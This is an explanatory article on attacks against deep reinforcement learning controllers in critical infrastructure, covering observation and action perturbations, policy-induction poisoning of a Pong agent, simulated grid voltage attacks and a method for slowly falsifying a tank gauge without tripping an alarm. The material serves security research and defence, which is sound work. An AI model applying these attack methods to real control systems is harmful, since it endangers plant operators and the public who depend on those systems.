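# Security of deep reinforcement learning in cyber-physical and critical systems, and the case for analytical bounds on vulnerability

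## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and how can it be attacked?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to control a system, such as a video game character, a robot arm, a set of traffic lights or part of a power grid. The network learns from a numerical reward for the results of its actions, rather than from examples of correct actions. A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better results become more likely. Researchers call the network and its learning algorithm together an agent.

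The security of such agents became a research subject in 2017, when Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir showed that small changes to what an agent observes can steer what it learns. They also called for an analysis relating this weakness to the network's architecture and the way the agent explores. Such an analysis would yield a bound, which is a proved limit on the harm that any attack of a given size can do. The need is greatest in cyber-physical systems, where software controls pumps, brakes and circuit breakers. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) argued in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these weaknesses rule out deep reinforcement learning for smart grids, traffic control and autonomous vehicles until they are mitigated.

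### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. A hypothetical water tank, with made-up numbers, illustrates them.

- The states, s, are the situations the system can be in. For the tank, the state is the water level.
- The actions, a, are the choices open to the agent: to open or to shut the inlet valve for the next minute.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. An open valve adds 6 cm a minute and consumers draw off between 2 and 4 cm, at random, so the level rises by 2 to 4 cm with the valve open and falls by 2 to 4 cm with it shut.
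- The reward, r, is the score for one step: 1 for a minute that ends with the level between 40 and 60 cm, and 0 for any other.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one minute away counts for 0.9 of an immediate one, and a reward two minutes away for 0.81.

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there.

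A policy, π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A simple policy for the tank opens the valve when the gauge reads below 50 cm and shuts it otherwise. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network serves as the policy.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value Vπ(s) is the expected discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, that an agent collects from state s if it follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Under the simple policy, once the level is near 50 cm, it stays between 46 and 54 cm. The agent therefore collects a reward of 1 every minute, and Vπ = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest value any policy could reach.

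All this assumes that the gauge is accurate. An agent observes its environment through sensors, and *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) notes that these observations may differ from the true state even when nobody interferes, because sensors are imprecise. When the gauge is wrong, the policy still acts on its reading, while the reward and transitions depend on the true water level.

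### How a deep Q-network learns

An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Those values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses each of them through the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

For a small problem, a computer can store Q in a table and apply the equation repeatedly until the entries stop changing. Real problems have too many states for a table. Demontis and colleagues estimate about 10²⁰ states for backgammon and note that driving usually has infinitely many. A network that estimates Q has to generalise from the states it has encountered to new ones.

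Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a network, the deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on seven Atari video games. It took the last four screens as input, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and had one output for each possible action. With the same design for every game, it beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

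Learning goes as follows. After every step the algorithm stores the experience (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, which in the Atari work held the most recent million frames. It then draws a small random batch from the memory, 32 experiences at a time, and computes a target for each:

y = r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)

Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between y and the network's current estimate of Q(s, a). Suppose the tank is at 52 cm, the agent shuts the valve, the level falls to 49 cm and the reward is 1. If the network's Q-values at 49 cm are 8 for opening the valve and 6 for shutting it, the target y is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If its estimate for shutting the valve at 52 cm was 7, the update raises that estimate.

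The replay memory exists because consecutive experiences resemble each other, and because an agent that learns only from its latest behaviour can fall into a feedback loop. If it prefers to go left, for example, it sees only what lies on the left and learns only about that. Drawing experiences at random from a long memory counters both problems. It also allows each experience to be used in many updates, which Mnih and colleagues count as an advantage, but this is a security weakness because a single falsified experience can also be used many times.

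Learning is also difficult because the target contains the network's own estimates. In ordinary supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples whose labels are fixed, but here the targets change whenever the weights do. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) describes the later form of the algorithm, which computes targets from a separate copy of the network, the target network, and updates that copy only at intervals. This makes learning more stable but does not protect against false observations. If an attacker alters s′, the maximum in the formula may be wrong, and the error passes into the estimate for s and from there into the targets of the states that lead to s.

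Policy-gradient methods train a network to output the action probabilities π(a | s) directly, without first estimating Q. After collecting some experience, the algorithm raises the probability of actions whose results were better than expected and lowers that of actions whose results were worse. In actor-critic methods such as A3C, a second output estimates V(s), which serves as the expected result. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that value-based methods are generally strongest when the agent chooses among a few distinct actions, while policy-based methods are better suited to continuous control, such as setting how far a valve opens. The difference also matters to an attacker, because a trained DQN normally takes its top-rated action. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch its choice, while a policy that outputs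 probabilities can shift gradually.

### Exploration

A reward evaluates only the action the agent took, so an agent that always took its top-rated action might never discover a better one. Exploration is the part of a learning algorithm that makes the agent try actions it does not currently rate best.

The simplest rule is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with a probability called the exploration rate and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Mnih and colleagues started the rate at 1, lowered it evenly to 0.1 over the first million frames and left it there for the rest of training. In the tank, which has two actions, half of the random picks match the top-rated action, so at a rate of 0.1 the agent sets the valve against its estimate in 5% of minutes, whatever the level.

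NoisyNet, the method of Fortunato and colleagues, puts the randomness into the network's weights. Each weight in the affected layers becomes μ + σ × noise, where the noise is a fresh random number with mean zero. Training adjusts both the centre μ and the spread σ. The agent takes the action with the highest score from the noisy network. Nobody has to schedule the amount of randomness, because training can raise or lower σ where that improves the result. The method doubles the number of parameters in those layers.

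The two methods also lead the agent to try different things. An ε-greedy agent flips the valve in isolated minutes. Noise in the weights could move the tank's threshold from 50 to 53 cm, so that the agent tests a different but coherent way of running the tank. The length of such a trial depends on the algorithm. The A3C version keeps the same noise for several steps, while the DQN version draws new noise before every action. Across 57 Atari games, Fortunato and colleagues found large gains over the ε-greedy versions of DQN and a smaller improvement for A3C.

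Papers use the symbol ε for three different quantities. Some use it for the exploration rate, which is a probability. Fortunato and colleagues use it for the noise on the weights, and papers on attacks use it for the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to one observation. From here on, ε means only the perturbation budget, except in the name "ε-greedy".

Exploration makes an agent harder to defend. The defender of an ordinary classifier can check for corrupted training data by looking for a shift in the data's distribution. Behzadan and Munir (2018) observe in "The Faults in Our π*s" that an exploring agent constantly shifts its own distribution, so the same check would raise alarms even without an attacker. They add that many agents keep some randomness after training, which makes it harder to tell an action forced by an attacker from an ordinary one.

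### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong output. Against a Q-network, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the top-rated action at s + δ different from the one at s. In a targeted attack, the new top-rated action must be one the attacker has chosen. Limiting δ requires a norm, which defines how to measure its size. For the gauge this is the change in centimetres, and for images it is often the largest change to any single pixel.

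Small changes to the input can have a large effect on the output because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 28,224 inputs, the number that enters the Atari network (84 × 84 × 4), and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker shifts each input by only 0.005, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then raises the score, by a total of 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 1.4. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.008, which is 168 times less. Over small changes, a deep network often behaves much like a weighted sum. The fast gradient sign method, which Behzadan and Munir (among others) used in early experiments, relies on this. It computes whether raising or lowering each input would advance the attacker's objective, then shifts every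 input by ε in that direction.

The calculation requires the network's weights, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker lacks. A black-box attacker can instead train a replica, compute the change on the replica and apply it to the target. This can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a change that fools one network often fools another that does the same task, even if the second has different weights or a different architecture. Behzadan and Munir report that in 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues compared two black-box attackers on Atari agents. One knew the target's training algorithm and its settings but not its random starting weights, and the other knew none of these. Both did damage, but the better-informed attacker did more. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection, but nobody can state in advance how much.

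An agent's wrong action changes the next state, so its effects can extend beyond the current step, but a mistake that looks bad now may do little harm later. The attacker's full problem is to choose a sequence of changes that minimises the expected discounted reward, which later theory formalises as a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

### Where and when an attacker can reach the agent

Surveys classify the points of attack differently. Wu and colleagues list environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies, while Ilahi and colleagues list state, action, reward and model. The decision process itself gives an attacker four channels, and the effect of attacking them depends on whether the agent is still learning.

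| Channel | Example in the tank | During learning | After deployment, with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The gauge shows 49 cm when the level is 57 | The agent learns from false experience | The policy responds to a state the tank is not in |
| Reward | Minutes at 80 cm earn a reward of 1 | The agent learns to pursue the wrong goal | No effect on the policy |
| Action | The valve shuts on the command to open | The agent credits the result to the wrong action | The tank gets the wrong command |
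| Dynamics | Someone opens a second inlet | The agent learns to run a different tank | The policy faces a tank it did not train on |

Poisoning means corrupting the observations, rewards or actions from which an agent learns. The 2017 attack was a form of poisoning called policy induction, in which the agent ends up with a policy the attacker chose. An observation attack on a deployed agent does not change its policy, and it does not change the true state either, at least until the agent acts on what it saw.

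One intrusion can affect several channels. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a car whose reward depends on its distance from the destination, as measured by satellite positioning, so a false position signal also corrupts the reward. Tampering with the replay memory can also affect several channels, because each entry holds observations, an action and a reward.

Attackers also have different goals. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to minimise the agent's return, those who want to force the system into a particular state, and those who plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Some attackers only want to copy the model, which disturbs nothing at the time but can prepare for a white-box attack. Attackers' budgets also differ. Behzadan and Munir describe some that cap the number of altered pixels in a frame and others that cap how often the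 attacker may alter a frame. A perturbation budget ε alone does not fully describe an attacker, because it limits the change to each observation but not how many observations the attacker can change.

### Safety and security

Work on safe reinforcement learning aims to prevent an agent from learning behaviour that breaks a stated rule, such as a rule that a car must avoid collisions. It guards against accidents caused by bad luck, faulty parts or situations that training left out, whereas security assumes an opponent who looks for the worst case and brings it about. Behzadan and Munir illustrate the gap with a driving agent whose policy is provably safe but that can still be forced into a collision by false sensor input. The proof remains correct, but it covers only what the policy does when its observations are true.

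The same kind of proof works for the tank's simple policy. If the gauge is right, the valve opens only below 50 cm, and one minute of filling adds at most 4 cm, so the level stays below 54. The valve shuts only at 50 cm or above, and one minute of draining removes at most 4 cm, so the level stays at 46 or higher. If an attacker can falsify each reading by up to ε centimetres, the valve may open at any level below 50 + ε, and the water can rise to just under 54 + ε. It can also sink to 46 − ε. For ε up to 6, the level stays between 40 and 60 whatever the attacker does. With ε = 8, the attacker can make a level of 57 read as 49, which opens the valve and brings the level to between 59 and 61 by the end of the minute.

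With no limit on ε, the attacker can keep the gauge reading at 45 cm indefinitely, so the valve never shuts. If the level starts at 50 cm and consumers draw a steady 3 cm a minute, it rises to 53, 56, 59 and then 62 cm. The agent collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of the 10 it would have collected without the attack. The difference, 7.29, is the value loss, which is the fall in expected discounted reward that an attack causes.

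Testing with random faults is a poor way to measure this risk. A gauge that occasionally errs by 8 cm will mostly do so in the middle of the band, where the error is harmless, while an attacker can wait until the level is high. Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues, in experiments summarised by Behzadan and Munir, tested this kind of timing on five Atari games. Their attack altered observations only when the gap between the agent's best and worst action was large. It did as much damage by altering a quarter of the observations as by altering all of them.

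A few lines of arithmetic give the tank's 6 cm margin because its policy has one input and one visible threshold. The Atari network has 28,224 inputs, and nobody can see from its weights where its decisions change.

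## Which critical systems use these agents, and what have attacks on simulated ones shown?

Reinforcement learning agents already control some industrial equipment, including a distillation tower, cooling plants in commercial buildings, gas turbines and coal-fired power stations. Where the safeguards are publicly known, conventional controls can take over from the agent. Researchers have tested attacks on simulated power networks and robots, but these simulations mostly leave out such safeguards.

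### Agents in service

Since 2022 a reinforcement learning agent has set two valves on a purification tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. The plant produces butadiene for synthetic rubber. Most of the distillation process was already automated, but operators still adjusted these valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the level in the tower stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible, a problem that conventional controllers had not fully solved. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the project, drawing on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. Yokogawa, the automation company that worked with ENEOS on the agent, sponsored the article, and the performance figures come from ENEOS itself.

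Engineers trained the agent on a simulator built from plant data, not on the running tower, and then examined its behaviour. If its actions were hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further. For the next six months the agent only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, typed into the plant's control system. After that it controlled the valves directly. In its first long trial, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 840 hours without an operator taking over and without any product outside specification. Over the following year it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

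Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the settings the agent can choose. The plant's alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions or shut equipment down. Operators can also switch the agent off and return to conventional control. Control Global mentions no learning after the agent entered service. If its weights are fixed, an attacker cannot poison it while it runs.

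The ENEOS agent may not use deep learning. The name of its algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, suggests that it uses kernel functions (formulas that measure how similar two situations are) instead of a many-layered network. If so, theorems about deep networks might not apply to it, but a false level reading can still mislead any controller that relies on the level.

Agents that cool buildings control the equipment largely indirectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments, reported in 2022, on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings managed with Trane Technologies. These were field experiments, not a lasting installation. The agent chose set points, which are target values for the existing controllers to track, and switched equipment on or off. When no available action was safe, it returned control to the building's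 conventional control program. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The handover protects against an attack only if the test for a safe action does not depend on readings that the attacker has changed.

The best-known case is the cooling of Google's data centres, but sources disagree about whether it used reinforcement learning. The power-systems review credits DeepMind with a reinforcement learning algorithm for it. The economics survey does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not a form of predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effect of each possible setting and a separate procedure picks the best one. It is plausible that the controller was predictive, because *Artificial Intelligence for Energy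 Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes neural networks that forecast a data centre's energy efficiency, and says that very large operators later used comparable methods to tune cooling set points. The distinction matters for security because, although false sensor readings can mislead either kind of system, a purely predictive one has no reward to corrupt and may have no exploration to exploit.

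The largest examples are in power stations. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists a controller that Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA developed in 2019 and installed on four gas turbines to lower nitrogen oxide emissions and reduce seasonal tuning. It also lists DeepThermal, a system for improving combustion at four large coal-fired stations in China, with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. Compared with the tank's single sensor, these give an attacker many more readings to choose from and the defender many more to check against one another.

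### Official guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. It applies to machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning, and most of its examples are predictive models that spot faults or forecast maintenance needs.

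The agencies advise operators to limit direct control by AI unless a human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI system does change the control of a plant, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. They also want operators to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. ENEOS has such a fallback. It also kept a human in the loop for six months, but since then nobody has approved each valve movement.

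CISA names data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the threats that operators should plan for, and recommends regular tests in which specialists try to break the system. It prefers networks that send data out of the plant over ones that let an outside AI system connect into it. It also warns about gathering operational data in one place, since an attacker who obtains the data can design a more precise attack. ENEOS's method illustrates this risk, because an attacker who stole plant data could also use it to build a realistic simulator and train an agent.

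A model loses accuracy as the plant changes, so CISA recommends updating it with new plant data. But each update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt what the agent learns, a risk that an agent with fixed weights avoids. To address this risk, the agencies recommend protecting the integrity of the data and validating models in simulation before deployment. Validation will catch a poisoned agent that behaves badly in the simulated situations, but may miss one that misbehaves only on a rare trigger.

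CISA's guidance tells operators to set thresholds for safe behaviour but gives no general method for calculating them. A mathematical bound could help. For example, operators could use the tank's 6 cm margin directly to set an alarm. None of the accounts cited here includes such a number for the agents described above.

### False voltage readings

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked an agent that controls voltage in a simulated local electricity network. Such networks must keep the voltage at every connection point, or bus, within 5% of its nominal value. Solar panels make this harder because their output varies. They used the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard test model, with 20 solar installations plus batteries, capacitors and adjustable transformers.

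The agent was a double deep Q-network, a variant of DQN that overestimates action values less. Once an hour it received the bus voltages, battery charge and current device settings, and chose new settings. Its reward fell when voltages went outside their limits, devices switched or power was lost in the lines.

The attacker knew the agent's weights and could change every voltage reading at every step, each by up to ε = 0.1 on a scale where the nominal voltage is 1. The aim was to push the agent towards the action that its own Q-network rated worst. Chung and Zhang compared two ways of calculating the change. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the best direction after each:

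s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇J(s⁽ᵏ⁾)) ]

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the altered observation after k steps, J is the function whose gradient guides the attack, and α is the step size. The operator Π clips each reading to within ε of its true value. The study used 20 steps with α = 0.0125.

The study tested the attacks over 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions. It also tested two agents that had been exposed to attacks during training, one to FGSM and the other to PGD.

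| Agent | Attack in the test | Mean reward per day | Voltage violations in 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Trained with FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| Trained with FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| Trained with PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| Trained with PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

Without an attack, the ordinary agent allowed about one violation every two hours. Under PGD it allowed between four and five every hour.

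The FGSM attack reduced the agent's reward more than the PGD attack did, but PGD caused almost twice as many voltage violations. Chung and Zhang attribute this to PGD's repeated refinement, which steered the agent more effectively towards actions that led to unsafe voltages. The reward also depends on switching and power losses, so it can fall a long way without a matching rise in violations. A bound on value loss, the measure most theory uses, would therefore not automatically limit the number of violations.

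The result also shows that neither attack was the worst possible. PGD reduced the agent's estimate of its action values twice as much as FGSM did, but it reduced the actual reward less. Both methods look for the action that seems worst at the current step, based on a network's estimates, which may be wrong. An attacker who planned over the whole day might do more harm.

The defence is adversarial training, which is meant to teach the agent to act well on false readings. The first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes let the agent learn the network's normal behaviour. After that, the algorithm replaced the next observation with an attacked one about half the time. The agent trained with PGD had no violations under either attack.

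Part of the improvement may come from better training in general. The ordinary agent had 650 violations even with no attack, so it was already a poor controller. Without attacks, both adversarially trained agents also earned more reward than the ordinary one (−6.88 and −6.73, against −7.11). Chung and Zhang found this surprising and suggest that the attacks exposed the agents to a wider range of conditions. The study trained only one agent of each kind, so luck may also have played a part.

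The zero-violation result covers two attacks that closely resembled those used in training. When the agent trained with PGD faced FGSM, it switched devices 8.69 times an hour, compared with 6.24 under PGD. Extra switching wears out capacitors and transformers, so the attack had a physical effect even though voltages stayed within limits.

Another measure of weakness is the size of the smallest successful attack. Chung and Zhang cite work by Wang and Pal (2023) on microgrids, which are small power networks that can run on their own. Wang and Pal trained an agent to find the smallest change to the inverters' control settings that would make a microgrid unstable. This gives an optimistic estimate of the safety margin, because a better attacker might find a smaller change.

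### An agent that defends a grid

In some studies the learning agent is the defender. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to operate batteries after an attacker has taken over several generators. Grid operators routinely check that the system can survive the loss of any single component, but this check assumes that components fail independently. An attacker may disable several at once and choose the most damaging combination.

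The simulation has three stages. It first calculates the cheapest safe output for every generator. An attacker then reduces some of those outputs, and finally the agent charges or discharges batteries to limit the damage. If generator i was producing pᵢ, the attack leaves pᵢ(1 − yᵢ), where yᵢ lies between 0 (no attack) and 1 (complete shutdown). The attacker chooses the values of yᵢ to raise generating costs, overload lines and push voltages out of range, subject to the budget

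y₁ + y₂ + … ≤ K

The study set K = 4, enough to shut down four generators completely. It used standard test networks with 30 and 57 buses.

On the 30-bus network, the attack lowered the voltage at the worst-affected of three selected buses from 1.01 to 0.97 times its nominal value, still within the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. Power line loads changed much more, with three selected lines going from roughly 8–35 MW to peaks of about 252, 162 and 152 MW. The agent returned the voltage to 1.01 and brought the line loads within their limits.

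Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that the agent met every operating constraint in every test, though they give the number of test scenarios as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. The cost of the agent's decisions differed from a conventional optimiser's by an average of 5.2% for the 30-bus network and 2.04% for the 57-bus network. The agent's main advantage was speed. Training took 27.6 hours, but each decision afterwards took 0.21 milliseconds. Direct optimisation took 817 times as long (about 0.17 seconds), and a predictive controller took 14,805 times as long (about 3 seconds).

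The simulation does not show how much this speed helps. Its equations describe power flow over a 24-hour day, but only once the network has settled. They leave out the swings in frequency and voltage in the first seconds after a generator fails, when a 3-second delay would matter most.

The test conditions also favoured the defender. The attacker could attack only generators with a battery beside them. Each battery could store 1,000 MWh and had a power rating between 30 and 80 MW, so a full one would last more than 12 hours even at 80 MW. More importantly, the agent received accurate information about the state of the grid, because the attacker changed the generators but not the measurements. A real intruder with control of four generators might also falsify the readings that the batteries depend on. Combining this attack with the one that Chung and Zhang studied would be a harder test than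 either alone.

The paper's convergence theorem shows that if training settles on a set of weights, those weights are a stationary point, meaning that small adjustments bring no further improvement. The theorem does not bound the damage that false observations could do to the trained agent.

### Altered commands to actuators

An attacker may also change the agent's commands on their way to the motors or valves, leaving the observations alone. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two simulated robots, a simple point robot and a two-wheeled car, each of which had learned to drive to a randomly placed goal. The attacker wanted to send the robot to a different place.

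The attacker was a second reinforcement learning agent. At every step it added a number to each of the robot's commands, and it earned a reward when the robot moved closer to the attacker's goal. This was a black-box attack, but the attacker needed a working copy of both the policy and its environment to practise on, and the ability to alter commands during the attack.

Altering a robot's commands is in principle a harder attack than altering its observations. The robot still senses its true position, so when an altered command pushes it off course, it steers back at the next step. A robot with false observations lacks the accurate information it needs to make that correction.

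The attack nevertheless worked well on the point robot. When the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart, the robot reached the attacker's goal an average of 11.1 times in 1,000 steps and its own goal only 0.8 times. The averages for the car, which is harder to control, were 5.5 and 4.7, with large differences between runs.

These figures come from an attacker that saw only the robot's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. A version that also saw the robot's sensor readings did worse, with 6.2 arrivals for the point robot and 1.5 for the car. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands contained enough information and that the extra readings acted as noise. An attacker can always ignore information, so a perfectly trained one would not have done worse with more of it. The gap reflects the difficulty of training the attacker, so the weaker result is not evidence that the robot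 is safe.

Lee and colleagues then trained 15 more policies for the car to find out why some resisted the attack better. The more resistant ones often gave commands at the limits of the permitted range, such as full power forwards or backwards. Earlier work by Russo and Proutiere, which Lee and colleagues cite, found that smooth policies, whose output changes little when the observation changes, are more resistant to false observations. Making a policy smoother to protect it from false observations may therefore make it easier to disrupt through its commands. Policies that keep switching between extremes also increase friction and wear in real machines.

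Adversarial training gave mixed results here. Training the robot and the attacker together from scratch failed, and so did training a new robot against an already trained attacker. It worked only when Lee and colleagues took a robot that could already drive and continued its training under attack. This halved the attacker's success rate, though the outcome still depended heavily on the random starting weights. Chung and Zhang similarly delayed their attacks until the agent had learned the basic task.

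### Access and alarms

These experiments assume that the attacker is already inside the system, and a simulation cannot show how likely that is. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from a security organisation for water utilities, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues cite the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. Intruders do reach control systems, but the simulated attacks described above require particular kinds of access.

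The voltage attack requires the most access, since the attacker must know the agent's weights, read all the voltages and replace them before the agent makes its hourly decision. An attacker with that much access might be able to open a circuit breaker directly, without deceiving the agent. This is a serious objection to treating white-box experiments as forecasts of real attacks. However, sensors and communication links in the field may be less well protected than the control room, and damage that looks like bad control is harder to trace than an open breaker. Designers also have reason to plan for an attacker who knows the weights, because it is hard to be sure nobody has copied them.

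An attacker who can change only a few readings is more plausible, but the voltage study did not test one. The result might be very different if the attacker controlled only 5 of the 123 buses.

The other unknown is whether the plant's alarms would detect the attack. The published numbers for the voltage study offer partial evidence. The permitted range, from 0.95 to 1.05, is 0.1 wide, the same size as the attacker's budget, so a full-sized change moves any safe voltage to the edge of the range or beyond it. Under FGSM, 92% of the altered readings had changed by the full amount, and an operator would have seen apparent violations across the network. Under PGD the share was 44%, which would still be easy to notice. Chung and Zhang chose the budget to challenge the agent without creating unrealistic states, but their simulation has no alarm to react to the altered readings. A smaller budget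 would make the attack less visible and probably less harmful, and varying it in an experiment could show how much damage an attack can do before an ordinary alarm goes off.

An alarm can fail too if it uses the same sensor as the agent, because a false reading may cause both to fail. At a plant such as ENEOS's, the choice of sensors for the interlocks therefore matters as much as the number of interlocks. CISA recommends alternative sensors as a check for this reason.

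An attacker might get past a simple alarm on the water tank by falsifying the gauge gradually. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the reading rises or falls by anything other than the tank's usual 2 to 4 cm a minute. If the true level is 57 cm, the attacker cannot suddenly make the gauge read 49, but can always report the smallest rise and the largest fall that the alarm allows. If consumers draw an average of 3 cm a minute, the gauge then drifts below the true level by about 1 cm a minute. After about eight minutes the error reaches 8 cm, enough to push the water out of its safe range without setting off the alarm. However, the false readings imply that consumers have drawn the maximum of 4 cm every minute, so a separate flow meter on the outlet would expose the attack.

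## How can altered observations change what an agent learns?

During learning, an agent uses each observation twice, once to choose its next action and once to judge the last one. A false observation can therefore have a lasting effect on the policy. In experiments, agents recovered when an attacker altered 20% or 40% of their observations, but not when the share was 80% or more. Attackers who also control the rewards can corrupt just one observation in 4,000 and still plant a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

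### The policy induction attack

A DQN's learning target, y = r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b), adds the network's discounted value estimate for the next observation, s′, to the reward, r. An attacker who alters s′ therefore changes the target without changing the reward.

In the earlier tank example, the agent shut the valve at 52 cm, the level fell to 49 cm and the target was 8.2. Suppose an attacker makes the gauge read 57 cm instead of 49, and the network's Q-values at 57 cm are 3 for opening the valve and 5 for shutting it. The target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The network's estimate for shutting the valve at 52 cm was 7, so the update lowers that estimate instead of raising it, even though shutting the valve was right and the reward was correct.

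The false reading of 57 cm also leads the agent to keep the valve shut, so the water falls from 49 to about 46 cm. The replay memory now holds an experience that starts at 57 cm and ends at 46, a drop that the real tank cannot produce in one minute. If this happens often, the agent learns to control a tank that behaves differently from the real one.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, turned this weakness into a method for teaching an agent a policy of the attacker's choice, π_adv. For each next state s′, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that satisfies

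action with the highest Q(s′ + δ, b) = π_adv(s′)

If the attack succeeds, the agent gives its highest rating to the action the attacker wants and usually takes it. The agent also uses that action's value to compute the learning target for the previous step.

The attacker must be able to alter each observation before the agent receives it. The attacker must also know the observation format, the reward function and roughly how often the agent updates its target network, though an attacker who does not know the reward function can try to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The attacker does not need the agent's weights or exact architecture, and cannot change the rewards or the learning algorithm.

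Before the agent starts learning, the attacker trains a network on the attacker's own reward function to get π_adv, and creates a replica of the agent with random starting weights. Once the agent starts learning, the replica trains on the same observations, actions and rewards. At every step, the attacker calculates δ on the replica, updates the replica with the altered experience and passes the altered observation to the agent. The replica can stand in for the agent because both estimate the same function from the same data, and adversarial examples often transfer between such networks.

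The replica has to keep learning because the agent's weights keep changing. The true rewards also make the attack harder. When the agent follows a false observation and loses a point, the lost point is counted correctly in its training target and lowers the value it assigns to the action. The attacker may then need a different δ to produce the same mistake.

### The Pong experiment

Behzadan and Munir tested the method on a version of Pong with a simple computer opponent. The agent saw four consecutive frames of 80 × 80 grey pixels and could move its paddle up or down or leave it still.

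They first tested whether small changes to observations could control the network's choices. At intervals during training, they drew 100 pairs of consecutive observations from the replay memory and altered the second in each pair to try to make the network rank a randomly chosen action above the one it currently rated best. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which alters only the most influential pixels, succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about 1% for every 100,000 observations of training.

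Next, they trained a second network of similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the changes calculated for the first network also affected the second. This test favoured the attacker, who would not normally know the architecture. In addition, policy induction requires changes that push the network towards the particular action the attacker wants, and a change can affect a network without doing this.

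In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the exact opposite of the game score, so π_adv was a policy for losing. The attacked agent soon performed worse than an unattacked one and kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one game, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may have affected the size of the gap. The comparison agent was also weak, winning only 51% of its games after about 16 hours of training, although two weeks of training raised this above 80%.

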